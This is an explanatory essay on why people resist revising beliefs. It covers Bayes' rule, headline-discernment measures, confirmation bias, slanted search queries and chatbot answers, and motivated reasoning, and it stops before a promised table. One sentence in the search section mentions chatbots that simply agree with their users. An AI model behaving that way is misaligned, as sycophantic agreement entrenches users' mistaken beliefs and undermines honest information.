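# Why people resist revising beliefs when shown evidence, and what this means for tools that aim to improve collective belief

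## What it means to revise a belief, and how resistance is measured

Belief revision is the change in a person's confidence in a claim after they learn something relevant to it. People often revise less than the evidence warrants. They keep believing something about a vaccine, a politician or their own past conduct after seeing good evidence against it, and they also accept new claims that have no evidence behind them. Psychologists have proposed many explanations, and four come up constantly: confirmation bias, motivated reasoning, cognitive dissonance and receptivity to bullshit (a technical term in this literature). Companies and researchers now build tools to correct beliefs on a large scale, such as warnings on social media posts, notes that users write under misleading claims, and AI systems that talk people through the evidence. What these tools can do depends a good deal on why people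 hold the false beliefs.

Before anyone can call a person's revision too small, though, they need some standard for how large it should have been.

### How far a belief should move

The usual standard is Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability that goes back to the British cleric Thomas Bayes. The most convenient version, which appears in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes’ Theorem* (2003), works with odds. The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a claim with an 80% chance of being true has odds of 4 to 1. The rule is then a single multiplication:

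posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior is how likely a person thinks a claim is before seeing new evidence, and the posterior is how likely they should think it is afterwards. The likelihood ratio is how much more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false.

Suppose a man is 80% sure that a supplement prevents colds. He then reads about a trial in which people who took it caught as many colds as people who didn't. If this result had a 20% chance of occurring if the supplement works and an 80% chance if it doesn't, the likelihood ratio is 20% divided by 80%, or one quarter. Multiplying his prior odds of 4 to 1 by one quarter gives odds of 1 to 1, so he should now be 50% sure.

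The strength of evidence for a belief depends only on how many times more likely the evidence is if the belief is true than if it is false. The tutorial *Introduction to Bayes' rule* gives a medical example in which one test flags 90% of sick people and 30% of healthy ones, and another flags 60% and 20%. A positive result is equally informative from either test, because it is three times as likely if the patient is sick as if they are healthy.

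The supplement user has revised his belief correctly and is still undecided. If he had started out 99% sure, the same trial should have left him about 96% sure, and a friend might well have called him stubborn. So someone who remains convinced after seeing good evidence hasn't necessarily resisted it. To show resistance, a researcher needs to know how sure the person was beforehand and how strong the evidence was, and in real disputes people disagree about both.

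### Four ways to fall short

The supplement user can go wrong at several points.

He might never read about the trial, because he only looks at websites that sell supplements. His belief then stays at 80%, even though he handled the evidence he saw correctly. The standard explanation for this failure to look is confirmation bias, the tendency to search for, weigh or recall evidence in ways that favour what one already believes.

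Or he reads about the trial and discounts it. He decides that the researchers probably botched the dosing, treats the result as only 1.5 times as likely if the supplement is useless as if it works, and lowers his confidence in the supplement to about 73%. He could be right about the dosing, and discounting is a failure only when the evidence deserved more weight. The main candidate explanation is motivated reasoning, which is reasoning steered by a wish to reach a particular conclusion rather than an accurate one. It overlaps with confirmation bias, since both involve weighing evidence, but confirmation bias doesn't require wanting a particular conclusion. The wish might come from cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding inconsistent thoughts or acting against one's beliefs. In theory, people reduce this discomfort by changing one of the conflicting thoughts or actions. A man who has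 spent ten years buying the supplement and pressing it on his relatives can get rid of the discomfort by dismissing the trial.

He might also accept the trial, drop to 50%, and be back at 75% a month later without having learned anything new. None of the four mechanisms explains this return very well. Dissonance might explain it if the discomfort lasts longer than his memory of the evidence, but ordinary forgetting may be enough.

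The remaining failure is the opposite one, accepting weak claims too easily. Bullshit receptivity, the tendency to rate meaningless but impressive-sounding statements as profound, is supposed to explain it. The idea is that people who do this also accept weak factual claims. Bullshit, in the technical sense, consists of statements that someone makes to impress or persuade without concern for whether they are true. A speaker who doesn't care about the truth would have said the same thing whether or not it was true, so the likelihood ratio of the statement is about 1, and by Bayes' rule hearing it should leave a listener's confidence unchanged.

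### The headline task

Much of the evidence on who believes false claims comes from one experimental design. Researchers show people true news headlines and ones that fact-checkers have debunked, and ask how accurate each one is. Pfänder and Altay (2025), in *Spotting false news and doubting true news*, pooled 67 articles that used this design, with 194,438 participants in 40 countries. A participant typically judged about 20 headlines, nearly always online. Some researchers format the headlines as Facebook posts, with a picture and a source, and others show only text. Participants answer yes or no, or use a scale, most often with four points from "not at all accurate" to "very accurate".

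In *Who Falls for Misinformation and Why?*, Hubeny, Nahon and colleagues (2025) ran a version of this experiment with American Democrats and Republicans, and it yields every measure that matters here. Each participant read 80 political headlines in plain black text and judged each one true or false. Half of the headlines were true. Of the 40 true headlines, 20 suited Democrats and 20 suited Republicans, and the 40 false headlines were split the same way.

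Each answer is one of four types. Calling a true headline true is a hit, and calling it false is a miss. Calling a false headline true is a false alarm, and calling it false is a correct rejection. The hit rate, H, is the share of true headlines that a person calls true, and the false-alarm rate, FA, is the share of false headlines that they call true.

The false-alarm rate, which is how often a person judges false claims to be true, doesn't show why they make that mistake. They may be unable to tell true from false, or they may say "true" to nearly everything. Signal detection theory, a framework that psychologists first used to study perception, separates these two problems.

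The picture behind it goes like this. Every headline gives the reader some feeling of plausibility. True headlines feel more plausible on average, but both kinds vary, so their plausibilities form two overlapping bell curves (of equal width, in the simplest version). The reader draws a line somewhere and accepts whatever falls above it. The distance between the centres of the two curves is the reader's truth sensitivity, d′. The position of the line, relative to the midpoint between the curves, is the reader's acceptance threshold, c. Nobody can observe the curves directly, but H and FA are enough to recover both numbers:

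d′ = z(H) − z(FA)

c = −0.5 × [z(H) + z(FA)]

Here z turns a proportion into a position on a standard bell curve, counted in standard deviations from the centre: z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1, and z(30%) is about −0.52. To see where the formulas come from, put the midpoint at zero, so that the curve for true headlines is centred at d′/2 and the curve for false ones at −d′/2. Then z(H) equals d′/2 − c and z(FA) equals −d′/2 − c. Subtracting one from the other leaves d′, and adding them leaves −2c. (A rate of exactly 0% or 100% would make z infinite. With 20 headlines in a category, Hubeny and colleagues replaced those rates with 2.5% and 97.5%.)

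A reader with a d′ of zero does no better than guessing. A reader with a positive c is reluctant and rejects more than an unbiased reader would, while one with a negative c is accepting. Two invented readers, Ruth and Carl, serve as an example.

| | Ruth | Carl |
|---|---|---|
| True headlines accepted (H) | 70% | 84% |
| False headlines accepted (FA) | 30% | 50% |
| Truth sensitivity (d′) | about 1.05 | about 0.99 |
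| Acceptance threshold (c) | 0 | about −0.50 |
| Falsehoods believed, out of 20 | 6 | 10 |

Ruth and Carl are almost equally good at telling true from false, but Carl believes far more falsehoods, and also more truths, because his threshold for belief is lower. A lesson in spotting fake news that only made Carl more suspicious of everything could reduce his false alarms to Ruth's level. The lesson would look successful if he were tested only on false headlines, but he would be no better at telling true from false and would now reject true stories he used to accept.

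The hit and false-alarm rates also supply the likelihood ratios used in Bayes' rule. As with a medical test, dividing the hit rate by the false-alarm rate gives the likelihood ratio of a positive result, which here is a reader judging a headline true. Ruth is about 2.3 times as likely to judge a true headline true as a false one, and Carl only about 1.7 times. But because Carl accepts so many headlines, his rejections are stronger evidence than Ruth's. He is about 3.1 times as likely to reject a false headline as a true one, compared with 2.3 times for Ruth. Anyone combining many people's verdicts would therefore benefit from knowing each person's hit and false-alarm rates.

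### Favouring one's own side

Hubeny and colleagues define myside bias in this task as a lower acceptance threshold for claims that suit one's views than for claims that don't. They compute the threshold, c, separately for the two kinds of headline and take the difference. Suppose Ruth, a Democrat, accepts 84% of the true headlines and 50% of the false ones when they are favorable to Democrats, but 50% and 16% when they are favorable to Republicans. Her c is about −0.5 for the congenial headlines and about +0.5 for the uncongenial ones, so her myside bias is about 1. Her d′ is about 0.99 for both, which means she distinguishes true headlines from false ones equally well on each side despite her strong partisan bias.

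The 274 participants in the political study averaged 0.52 on d′, 0.38 on c and 0.66 on myside bias. They were less discerning than either invented reader and more reluctant to call anything true.

We can't tell from the index why the thresholds differ. Ruth might protect her party because threats to it feel bad, which would be motivated reasoning. Or she might think, based on what she has read, that flattering stories about Republicans are usually wrong, in which case her prior would explain the difference. Both would produce the same pair of numbers.

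Many studies, instead of reporting d′ and c, subtract the average accuracy rating of false headlines from that of true ones and call the difference discernment. Pfänder and Altay had to use this measure because they were pooling averages, but they found that their main results also held under d′ and c wherever they had the raw answers.

A larger worry is that many experiments don't allow either calculation. *What do we study when we study misinformation?* (Murphy, de Saint Laurent and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 759 studies in which researchers showed people misinformation. Of these, 78% measured belief, but only 45% included true items as well as false ones, and about 7% reported any measure of discernment. The results reported in the rest would not show whether someone like Carl had become better at telling true claims from false ones or merely more suspicious.

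Another limitation of the headline task is that it measures what people accept at one moment, usually without giving them any evidence to react to. It suits the study of who accepts weak claims too easily. But it can't show whether someone discounted evidence, which requires measuring their belief before and after they see it, or whether they returned to their old belief, which requires a later measurement as well. Murphy and colleagues found that fewer than 7% of studies left any delay between showing the misinformation and measuring its effect, and where the length of the delay was reported, it was seldom more than a week.

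### Measuring how people think

Researchers often ask whether a certain style of thinking goes with better judgement, and two measures of thinking style are common in their studies.

*Cognitive Reflection and Decision Making* (Frederick, 2005) introduced the Cognitive Reflection Test (CRT), which has three short problems. The best known is this: a bat and a ball together cost $1.10, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball, so how much is the ball? Ten cents comes to mind, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20. The correct answer is five cents. Frederick gave the test to 3,428 people, mostly university students; 33% got nothing right and 17% got all three. He also found evidence that the wrong answer comes to mind first. On the answer sheets, 10 cents was often crossed out next to 5, never the reverse, and people who answered 10 cents thought the problem was easier than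 those who got it right.

The test is supposed to capture the disposition to check a first answer before giving it. How purely it does so is doubtful. Checking doesn't help someone who can't do the sum, as *Cognitive reflection vs. calculation in decision making* points out, and people who have met the puzzle before can answer from memory, which is the concern of *A limitation of the Cognitive Reflection Test*. Some researchers therefore add or substitute problems without arithmetic, and Hubeny and colleagues used four of these alongside the original three. A typical one is about a runner who overtakes the person in second place. (The runner is now second, though "first" is the answer that comes to mind.)

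Actively open-minded thinking is the disposition to seek and use evidence against one's own beliefs. The psychologist Jonathan Baron named it, and Stanovich and Toplak (2023), in *Actively Open-Minded Thinking and Its Measurement*, describe 25 years of trying to measure it. Their current questionnaire has 13 statements, such as "Changing your mind is a sign of weakness", which people rate on a six-point scale from strongly disagree to strongly agree. Earlier versions asked about changing one's "beliefs". Stanovich and Toplak suspected that religious people took this to mean their faith, while secular people thought of something they could give up easily, such as a preference for a particular deli. An experiment supported this by showing that the word inflated the link between religiosity and low scores, so the new version mostly uses "opinions" instead.

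A deeper problem is that it is easier to agree that one should consider contrary evidence than to consider it. Scores on the questionnaire predict performance on many reasoning tasks, but they don't predict who avoids myside bias. Stanovich and Toplak conclude that to learn how people treat contrary evidence on a contested issue, researchers have to show them evidence against a specific belief they hold and observe what they do with it.

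## Confirmation bias in searching for and weighing evidence

Confirmation bias can affect how a person searches for evidence without affecting how they weigh it, or the reverse. Both forms are real, but each explains less about why people resist revising their beliefs than is commonly assumed.

### The 2-4-6 task

Much of the research on how people look for evidence goes back to a small experiment reported in *On the failure to eliminate hypotheses in a conceptual task* (Wason, 1960). Wason told 29 psychology undergraduates, one at a time, that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fitted a simple rule he had in mind, and asked them to discover it. Each student wrote down three numbers and a reason for choosing them, and Wason said whether the numbers fitted. Students could do this as often as they liked, and were to announce a rule only when highly confident of it. If the rule was wrong, Wason told them so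 and they continued until they found the right one, gave up or reached the 45-minute limit.

The rule was any three numbers in increasing order. Of the 29 students, six announced the correct rule on their first attempt, 22 announced a wrong one, and one never announced a rule.

The record of one 19-year-old shows how people went wrong. She tried 8-10-12, 14-16-18, 20-22-24 and 1-3-5, which all fitted, and announced that you start with any number and add two each time. Told this was wrong, she tried 2-6-10 and 1-50-99, and announced that the middle number is the average of the other two. Then she tried 3-10-17 and 0-3-6, and announced that the gaps between neighbouring numbers are equal, which is almost the same rule in different words. She tried 12-8-4, which didn't fit, and announced that you add the same number each time. Finally she tried 1-4-9, the first of her triples with unequal gaps.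 It fitted, and she had the answer after 17 minutes.

Her first four triples taught her very little. The triple 8-10-12 is certain to fit whether the rule is "add two" or "any increasing numbers". The likelihood ratio between the two hypotheses is therefore 1, so by Bayes' rule even a thousand such answers would have given her no reason to prefer one to the other. A triple like 2-4-7 would have settled the matter, because it can't fit if the rule is "add two".

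Of the 22 students whose first announcement was wrong, 15 had not written a single triple that conflicted with any of the reasons they had given. The 22 had tried fewer than four triples on average, while the six successful students had tried eight. Wason concluded that very few intelligent young adults spontaneously test their beliefs when a problem doesn't look scientific.

That is a lot to conclude from 29 students and one puzzle, and Wason suggested another explanation for some of them. They may have been used to number puzzles with only one right answer, and so assumed that a rule that fitted 2-4-6 must be correct. Ten students found the correct rule at their second announcement, once they knew that a plausible rule could be wrong. But this explanation doesn't work for the nine who announced two or more wrong rules, since they had already learned that more than one rule was possible.

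### When testing for a "yes" is the better strategy

Wason took the students' choices as a failure of reasoning. Klayman and Ha (1987), in *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing*, argued that the students were using a sensible strategy that happened to fail on this puzzle. In what they called the positive test strategy, people test a hypothesis by looking at cases that should have the property if the hypothesis is right. A student who thinks the rule is "add two" makes a positive test if she tries 8-10-12, and a negative test if she tries 2-4-7, expecting a "no".

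A positive test can refute a hypothesis. If Wason's rule had been "three even numbers", the student who believed in "add two" would have tried 1-3-5, heard that it didn't fit, and dropped her hypothesis. If the rule had been "consecutive even numbers", only positive tests could have refuted her hypothesis. A triple that doesn't go up by two can't be a run of consecutive even numbers, so every negative test would have produced the "no" she expected.

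How a wrong hypothesis differs from the truth determines which kind of test is more likely to expose it. Suppose 10 people in a town of 1,000 have a disease, and a doctor's theory about who gets it picks out 10 people, of whom 5 are ill. If she examines someone the theory picks out (a positive test), she has a 50% chance of finding a healthy person and learning that the theory is wrong. If she examines one of the other 990, she has about a 0.5% chance (5 in 990) of finding a patient the theory missed. The positive test is therefore 99 times as likely to reveal the error.

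The general result follows in a few steps. Let p be the share of all cases that have the property, and suppose the hypothesis picks out the same share. Then the number of cases it wrongly includes must equal the number it wrongly leaves out. The wrongly included cases are spread over a fraction p of the population, and the wrongly omitted ones over a fraction 1 − p. So:

chance that a positive test refutes = chance that a negative test refutes × (1 − p) / p

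The positive test is the better choice whenever p is below one half. Klayman and Ha point out that people mostly ask about properties that only a minority of cases have, such as which patients have a disease or which stars have planets.

Positive testing fails when the hypothesis is much narrower than the true rule. About one in six random triples fits the true rule in Wason's task, which is increasing order. That is rare enough to favour positive tests, but "add two" covers only a small fraction of those triples and no others, so a positive test cannot refute it. Wason designed the task to have this feature.

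The strategy can also be wrong when one kind of mistake does much more harm than the other. An employer who mainly wants to avoid hiring incompetent people can reasonably check only the people he hired. A doctor screening for a dangerous contagious disease needs to re-examine some of the people she declared healthy, because missing a case is the worse mistake. Klayman and Ha think people test positively by default, without working out whether it suits the situation. They think this usually does no harm, but people keep doing it in situations where it misleads them.

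An experiment by Tweney and colleagues (1980), which Klayman and Ha describe, supports this reading. It used Wason's task, but the experimenters labelled increasing triples "DAX" and all others "MED" instead of saying whether each triple fit the rule. Participants succeeded much more often, although they made even fewer negative tests than usual. They treated DAX and MED as two rules to discover and ran positive tests on both, and a positive test of MED also served as a negative test of DAX. This would be hard to explain if the original students had been protecting a favourite theory, and people have little invested in a rule about three numbers anyway.

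### Search terms that lean towards an answer

A search engine query can also be a positive test. Someone who suspects that caffeine is healthy searches for "caffeine health benefits" and gets pages about benefits, because search engines are built to return the most relevant pages. Leung and Urminsky (2025), in *The narrow search effect and how broadening search promotes belief updating*, ran 21 studies of this problem with 9,906 people. They also found that in the weeks after the 2020 US presidential election, the more Republican a state's vote, the more its residents searched Google for phrases like "Trump won" rather than "Biden won".

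In one study, 768 people rated their beliefs on six subjects, among them caffeine, nuclear energy and future crime rates, and wrote a search term they would use to learn more. A research assistant who didn't know the hypothesis rated which way each term leaned. The terms leaned only weakly towards what people already believed, with correlations between 0.13 and 0.24. Most terms didn't lean either way, and the share that did ranged from 9% for crime rates to 34% for the economic effects of the coronavirus.

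The correlation was higher, at 0.34, when 713 other people each picked a food or drink whose health effects they were unsure about. Only 8% of them said they had chosen their search term to confirm what they believed, and excluding them hardly changed the result. People aren't always right about their own motives, but this fits Klayman and Ha's view that people ask questions this way by default, without any particular motive.

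To measure how slanted queries affect beliefs, Leung and Urminsky randomly assigned 1,658 participants to search Google for one of two opposite terms, such as "nuclear energy is good" and "nuclear energy is bad", rather than letting them choose. On all six subjects, beliefs after the search differed in the direction of the assigned term. The gap between the groups ranged from 0.29 standard deviations for crime rates to 1.39 for nuclear energy. The researchers also showed other participants identical, balanced results on caffeine under three different search terms, two of them slanted. Beliefs didn't differ between these groups, so the content of the results had caused the differences in the main studies.

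Leung and Urminsky showed 774 people answers that ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) had given to the same opposite queries. These answers also shifted people's beliefs, even though they mentioned the other side. For instance, a reply about caffeine's benefits added that too much causes insomnia and a fast heartbeat. The gap between the groups, in standard deviations, was about the same for ChatGPT as for Google on gas prices (0.53 against 0.54), larger on crime rates (0.53 against 0.29) and much smaller on nuclear energy (0.50 against 1.39). These were separate studies with different participants, so we can't use them to rank the two technologies, but using a chatbot clearly didn't remove the problem.

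An early AI version of Microsoft's Bing sometimes rewrote slanted queries before searching, turning "nuclear energy is good" into "nuclear energy pros and cons". It didn't do this consistently, and in a further study with Bing the effect appeared again for caffeine. These systems are now old, and newer ones may treat slanted questions differently. Chatbots that simply agree with their users are another problem.

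Leung and Urminsky had 751 people rate their beliefs about caffeine, search Google and rate their beliefs again. Half used their own search term, and the other half all used "caffeine health benefits and risks". This study is a better guide to how much people's own queries preserve their beliefs than the large gaps between assigned groups, because few people would choose such slanted terms for themselves. Among people who used their own term, someone who started one point higher on the scale ended up 0.64 points higher on average, compared with 0.55 among those who used the broad term. The broad search therefore modestly reduced the influence of earlier beliefs. Leung and Urminsky also estimated that the slant of people's queries accounted for 0.045 of the 0.64, or about 7%. Their ratings of slant were rough, so the true share may be somewhat higher. Still, most of the persistence in this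 study had some other source, and part of it was surely reasonable, since nobody should forget everything they know about caffeine after one search.

Leung and Urminsky then tried several remedies. Asking people to do a second search showed no benefit, though with 130 participants the study could easily have missed a small one. A prompt worked better when people were assigned to search for caffeine's benefits or its risks. Some first had to consider how their beliefs might differ if they had used the opposite term, which roughly halved the gap between the benefits and risks groups, from 1.67 points to 0.87.

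The researchers had more success changing the results than trying to influence users directly. In one study, 793 people typed their own question about age and mental ability into a chatbot built on ChatGPT. The researchers had prompted the chatbot to give half of them the most relevant and accurate answer possible, and the other half an answer of up to the same length that covered pros, cons and several perspectives. People who got the broad answer rated the effect of age on mental ability more favourably (3.98 against 3.40) and found the answer just as useful and relevant. A similar study with a custom search engine found nearly the same difference.

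Leung and Urminsky take this as evidence that broader information helps people to update, but in these two studies they compared each group's average belief after the search, and a more favourable average isn't necessarily more accurate. Where the evidence is lopsided, giving both sides equal room could make people's beliefs less accurate, and they acknowledge that broader results would expose some users to more misinformation. They also mostly picked subjects on which people change their minds fairly easily, and they expect broader results to have less effect where opinions are politically charged.

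### Rating the evidence: the death penalty experiment

*Biased assimilation and attitude polarization* (Lord, Ross and Lepper, 1979) reports the classic experiment on a charged subject, capital punishment. The researchers surveyed 151 Stanford undergraduates and chose 48 with strong and consistent views, half in favour of the death penalty and half against. They gave all 48 the same mixed evidence and asked for their opinion of it.

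Each student read about two fictional studies of whether the death penalty deters murder. One compared murder rates in 14 states before and after they adopted the death penalty. The other compared 10 pairs of neighbouring states, one with the death penalty and one without. One study supported deterrence and the other contradicted it, and Lord and colleagues varied which method went with which conclusion.

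Each student first read a card with a study's result and rated how far it had changed their views, on a scale from −8 to 8. The student then read details of the method, with criticisms, and rated how well the researchers had done the study and how convincing it was. After explaining these ratings in writing, the student rated their change of view again. They then repeated these steps with the other study.

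In one experiment, supporters of the death penalty thought a study that supported deterrence was better done than one that contradicted it, and opponents thought the reverse. This is biased assimilation, the tendency to judge evidence as stronger when it agrees with what one already believes. Lord and colleagues, who ran the experiment, suggested that people accept agreeable evidence at face value and scrutinise the rest. Edwards and Smith (1996) later called the bias the prior belief effect and tried to identify its mechanism.

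The finding about ratings has held up well. In *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?*, Guess and Coppock (2020) describe repeating the experiment online with 118 people in 2014. They used the original wording with updated dates and found very similar differences.

| Average rating, from −8 to 8 | Supporters, 1979 | Opponents, 1979 | Supporters, 2014 | Opponents, 2014 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
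| How well done: study supporting deterrence | 1.5 | −2.1 | 4.02 | −0.56 |
| How well done: study contradicting deterrence | −1.6 | −0.3 | 0.78 | 2.25 |
| Reported change in support for the death penalty | 1.5 | −1.7 | 2.58 | −3.06 |

The experiment became famous for the result in the last row, which seemed to suggest that mixed evidence pushes people's opinions further apart. After reading the same two studies, supporters of the death penalty reported becoming more favourable to it, and opponents reported becoming less favourable.

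When students had seen only the result cards, both supporters and opponents of the death penalty reported moving with the evidence, towards it after one study and away from it after the other. Their responses diverged only after they had read the methods and criticisms, which gave them something to object to. At that point, supporters reported that even the study contradicting deterrence had made them more favourable to the death penalty, by 0.7 points.

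### Why reported change is weak evidence of change

Lord and colleagues asked students how much their views had changed, rather than asking for the views again at the end and comparing the answers. To report a change accurately, a person has to remember exactly where they stood before and compare that with where they stand now, which they may not be able to do. They may also use the question to express disapproval of what they read. For example, a supporter of the death penalty who has just read what he considers a shoddy attack on it can object by answering that he is now more in favour than ever.

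Later researchers got a different result when they asked for people's views before and after reading the evidence. According to Guess and Coppock, no replication that measured change this way has found that mixed evidence polarised attitudes. In four studies, Miller, McHoskey and colleagues (1993) found substantial bias in how people judged essays on two controversial issues, and polarisation in the change that people *reported* on capital punishment. Kuhn and Lao (1996), in *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes*, concluded that real polarisation happens after people read mixed evidence, but not often. They also distinguished it from a similar-looking shift, in which someone with no opinion forms a moderate one.

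The 1979 experiment had no comparison group, so even measuring the students' views before and after wouldn't show whether the evidence had changed them. All 48 students read one study on each side of the death penalty debate. If supporters had become more extreme, the cause could have been the evidence or just an hour of thinking about the issue. To tell which, researchers have to randomly assign people to read different evidence.

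### What happens when researchers vary the evidence

Guess and Coppock ran three experiments to look for backlash, in which evidence for one side moves some group towards the other side. Backlash is closely related to the backfire effect in research on corrections.

The death penalty experiment had 683 participants, all with clear views. Each read two studies, as in 1979, but the pair could be any combination of supporting, contradicting and inconclusive. At the end, Guess and Coppock asked participants directly for their views, on seven-point scales. Replacing two studies that contradicted deterrence with two that supported it raised belief in deterrence by about one point among both supporters and opponents of the death penalty.

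Supporters and opponents both moved more in response to evidence against their side, the opposite of what one would expect from biased assimilation. Each contradicting study lowered supporters' belief in deterrence by about 0.36 points, while each supporting study raised it by only 0.12. Among opponents, a supporting study raised belief by 0.31 and a contradicting one lowered it by 0.20. This may be because people who are already near the top of a scale have little room to move up, and evidence for something they already believe gives them little reason to.

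This experiment also included a direct test of the 1979 claim, since some participants read one study on each side and others read two inconclusive ones. If mixed evidence polarises, it should have raised supporters' belief in deterrence and lowered opponents'. Compared with the inconclusive pair, it raised belief in both groups, by 0.28 and 0.30 points. (The estimate for supporters was too imprecise to distinguish from zero.)

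In the second experiment, 1,170 people watched two videos about the US minimum wage. The videos were both in favour of raising it, both against, one of each, or both neutral. Compared with people who saw one video on each side, those who saw two favourable videos wanted a higher minimum wage, by about $1.40 among initial supporters of a rise and $0.60 among initial opponents. Two unfavourable videos lowered the preferred wage by $1.70 among supporters and $0.70 among opponents. Both groups moved in the direction the videos argued for, but opponents moved less than half as far in dollars.

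The remaining experiment tested evidence about gun control on a nationally representative sample of 2,122 Americans in June 2016. It took place less than three weeks after the mass shooting in Orlando, Florida, when Guess and Coppock thought backlash would be especially likely. Participants read evidence that states with stricter gun laws had fewer gun deaths, evidence that they had more, or nothing. Most of the effects were close to zero. The clearest was among supporters of stricter laws, whose support fell by 7 or 8 percentage points after they read the evidence against their position.

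Across the three experiments, Guess and Coppock estimated 24 effects on people who started out on one side or the other, and 23 were in the direction of the evidence. Eleven were statistically significant. In the minimum wage and death penalty experiments, they questioned people again at least 10 days later, and the effects remained, though somewhat smaller.

Some individuals could have moved away from the evidence without this showing in the average. Guess and Coppock used a statistical model to estimate an effect for each participant from characteristics such as party, ideology and the strength of their views. For a minority, the estimate pointed away from the evidence, but none of these estimates could be distinguished from zero. The method could still miss people who differ in ways the researchers didn't measure.

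### Moving in parallel

Coppock's book *Persuasion in Parallel* argues that when people on opposite sides receive the same information, they usually move in the same direction and by similar amounts. Coppock (2016) had already assembled 20 studies on subjects including immigration, mental health and the death penalty. The amounts are only roughly similar, as the minimum wage results show. In the death penalty experiment, the groups' beliefs about deterrence moved together, but supporters' attitude to the punishment itself moved about three times as far as opponents' (0.68 points against 0.22).

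Bayes' rule would produce roughly parallel movement. Suppose one woman is 80% sure that the death penalty deters murder and another is only 20% sure. Both read a study whose result is half as likely if deterrence is real as it is if deterrence isn't, so both multiply their odds by one half. The first woman's odds fall from 4:1 to 2:1, or 67%, and the second's fall from 1:4 to 1:8, or 11%. Both have revised their beliefs correctly, but they still disagree almost as much as before.

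People who rate unwelcome studies as worse still move about as far in response to them. A person can find fault with a study and still give it some weight. The man who suspected that a supplement trial had botched the dosing still lowered his confidence from 80% to 73%. If people's ratings exactly matched the weight they gave each study, mixed evidence should have pushed the two sides apart, but on the best measurements it generally doesn't. People probably use ratings partly to express disagreement. A low rating also isn't always a mistake, since someone with good grounds for a belief has some reason to doubt a study that contradicts it.

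These findings come from fairly calm settings in which researchers showed people the evidence. Guess and Coppock suspect that people might respond differently in a bitter argument, where the evidence comes from an insulting opponent. Outside an experiment, people can also avoid the evidence altogether. Many choose entertainment over news and so miss evidence on every side. Those who do follow politics seem to see news from the other side too. In a 2015 study that Guess and Coppock cite, partisan Facebook users preferred news that suited their views but still read a good deal that didn't.

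## Motivated reasoning, and whether reasoning skill makes it worse

The students who found fault with unwelcome studies of the death penalty may have wanted those studies to be wrong, or may just have found them implausible given their other beliefs. Psychologists struggled for decades to tell these explanations apart. In the 1970s, critics argued that they could explain every supposed case of wishful thinking without mentioning wishes, and the debate stalled. Kunda (1990), in *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*, tried to restart it by working out how a wish could change someone's reasoning.

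### What wanting a conclusion can do

Kunda distinguishes between accuracy goals, where a person wants the right answer, whatever it is, and directional goals, where a person wants a particular answer. Either kind of goal can influence which memories and rules of thumb the person uses to reason about a problem.

Accuracy goals usually help. In experiments that Kunda reviews, people who expected to have to justify their judgements relied less on first impressions and ethnic stereotypes. The psychologist Philip Tetlock found that this worked only if people were told they would have to justify their judgements before they were shown the evidence. Telling them afterwards, just before they gave their verdict, made no difference. But trying hard doesn't help people who use the wrong method, and it can backfire. In another of Tetlock's experiments, people who expected to justify their predictions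 about someone were more swayed by irrelevant facts about that person, apparently because they were thinking in more complex ways.

Kunda's central claim is that people with directional goals can't believe whatever they like. They try to build a case that would persuade a neutral observer, and they reach the conclusion they want "only to the extent that reason permits". But wanting that conclusion skews their search for material to support it, and because they don't notice this, they feel objective.

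Kunda and two colleagues tested the idea by leading some people to believe that introversion was desirable and others that extraversion was. Those led to favor introversion recalled more introverted episodes from their own lives, and in another experiment they recalled them faster. But when the researchers tried this with people they had already identified as extraverts or introverts, the extraverts still described themselves as considerably more extraverted than the introverts did, so people's self-image changed only within limits.

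The man who takes a supplement for colds is in the same position. He can't declare the trial wrong just because he would like it to be. He needs a reason, such as botched dosing, and if the trial was good he may not find one that satisfies him. This would help explain why people usually shift their beliefs towards evidence they dislike, even while complaining about it.

Kunda's account leaves open what happens when a person is unusually good at reasoning. That skill makes them better equipped to find the truth if they want it, but it can also help them build a case for a conclusion they prefer that other people couldn't build.

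### Protecting one's place in a group

Dan Kahan, a law professor at Yale, proposed that people reason in ways that protect their standing in groups that matter to them, which he calls identity-protective cognition. Kahan, Peters and colleagues argue in *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government* (2017) that this can make good sense for the individual. One person's opinion about climate change has practically no effect on the climate. But if that person's friends and colleagues treat the opinion as a sign of whose side someone is on, a person who disagrees with them could lose trust, friendships or even work. Everyone can therefore be acting in their own interest while the public fails to agree on facts that affect them all.

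Kahan and colleagues think this happens only with the few facts that have come to signal membership in a group. Americans don't divide along party lines over whether antibiotics work, for instance, and on such matters the researchers expect people who understand science better to hold more accurate beliefs. On the facts that signal membership, they expect more skilled partisans to be further apart, because skilled people have as much reason as anyone to stay in line with their group and are better at finding arguments for doing so.

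The rival view, which Kahan and colleagues call the science comprehension thesis, is that the public disagrees about such facts because many people can't follow the evidence. If so, opposing partisans who reason well should disagree less than those who reason poorly.

### The skin cream and the gun ban

To test these predictions, Kahan and colleagues gave 1,111 American adults a small table of results from a made-up experiment. One version showed what happened to patients with a skin rash who did or didn't use a new cream. Participants had to say whether people who used the cream were more likely to get better or to get worse than those who didn't.

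| | Rash got better | Rash got worse | Share who got better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used the cream | 223 | 75 | 75% |
| Didn't use the cream | 107 | 21 | 84% |

Participants didn't see the last column, which is the key to the problem. Far more patients used the cream than didn't (298 against 128), so the fair comparison is between the percentages who improved, and that percentage was higher without the cream. Many people instead notice that most patients who used the cream improved (223 against 75). Others notice that more patients improved with the cream than without it (223 against 107). Both shortcuts wrongly suggest that the cream works.

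Another group saw the same numbers with the column headings swapped. In this version, 25% of patients improved with the cream and 16% without it, so the cream helped. Both shortcuts suggested that it did harm. The researchers chose the numbers so that a quick look would always give the wrong answer.

The remaining participants saw the same numbers in a table about cities that had or hadn't banned people from carrying concealed handguns. The columns showed how many cities had seen crime decrease and how many had seen it increase. This table also had two versions with opposite headings, so the data, read correctly, showed cities with the ban doing worse than cities without it in one version and better in the other. Each participant saw only one of the four tables.

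Everyone also took a nine-question test of numeracy, which is the ability and inclination to reason with numbers. Overall, 59% of participants got the problem wrong. On the skin cream version, more numerate people did better, and politics made no difference. Among people in roughly the top tenth on numeracy, 75% read the skin cream table correctly, but only 57% of people at that level read the gun table correctly.

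Kahan and colleagues then used a statistical model to compare partisans who got seven numeracy questions right with those who got three right. The next table shows how many percentage points more likely the high scorers were to read the gun data correctly.

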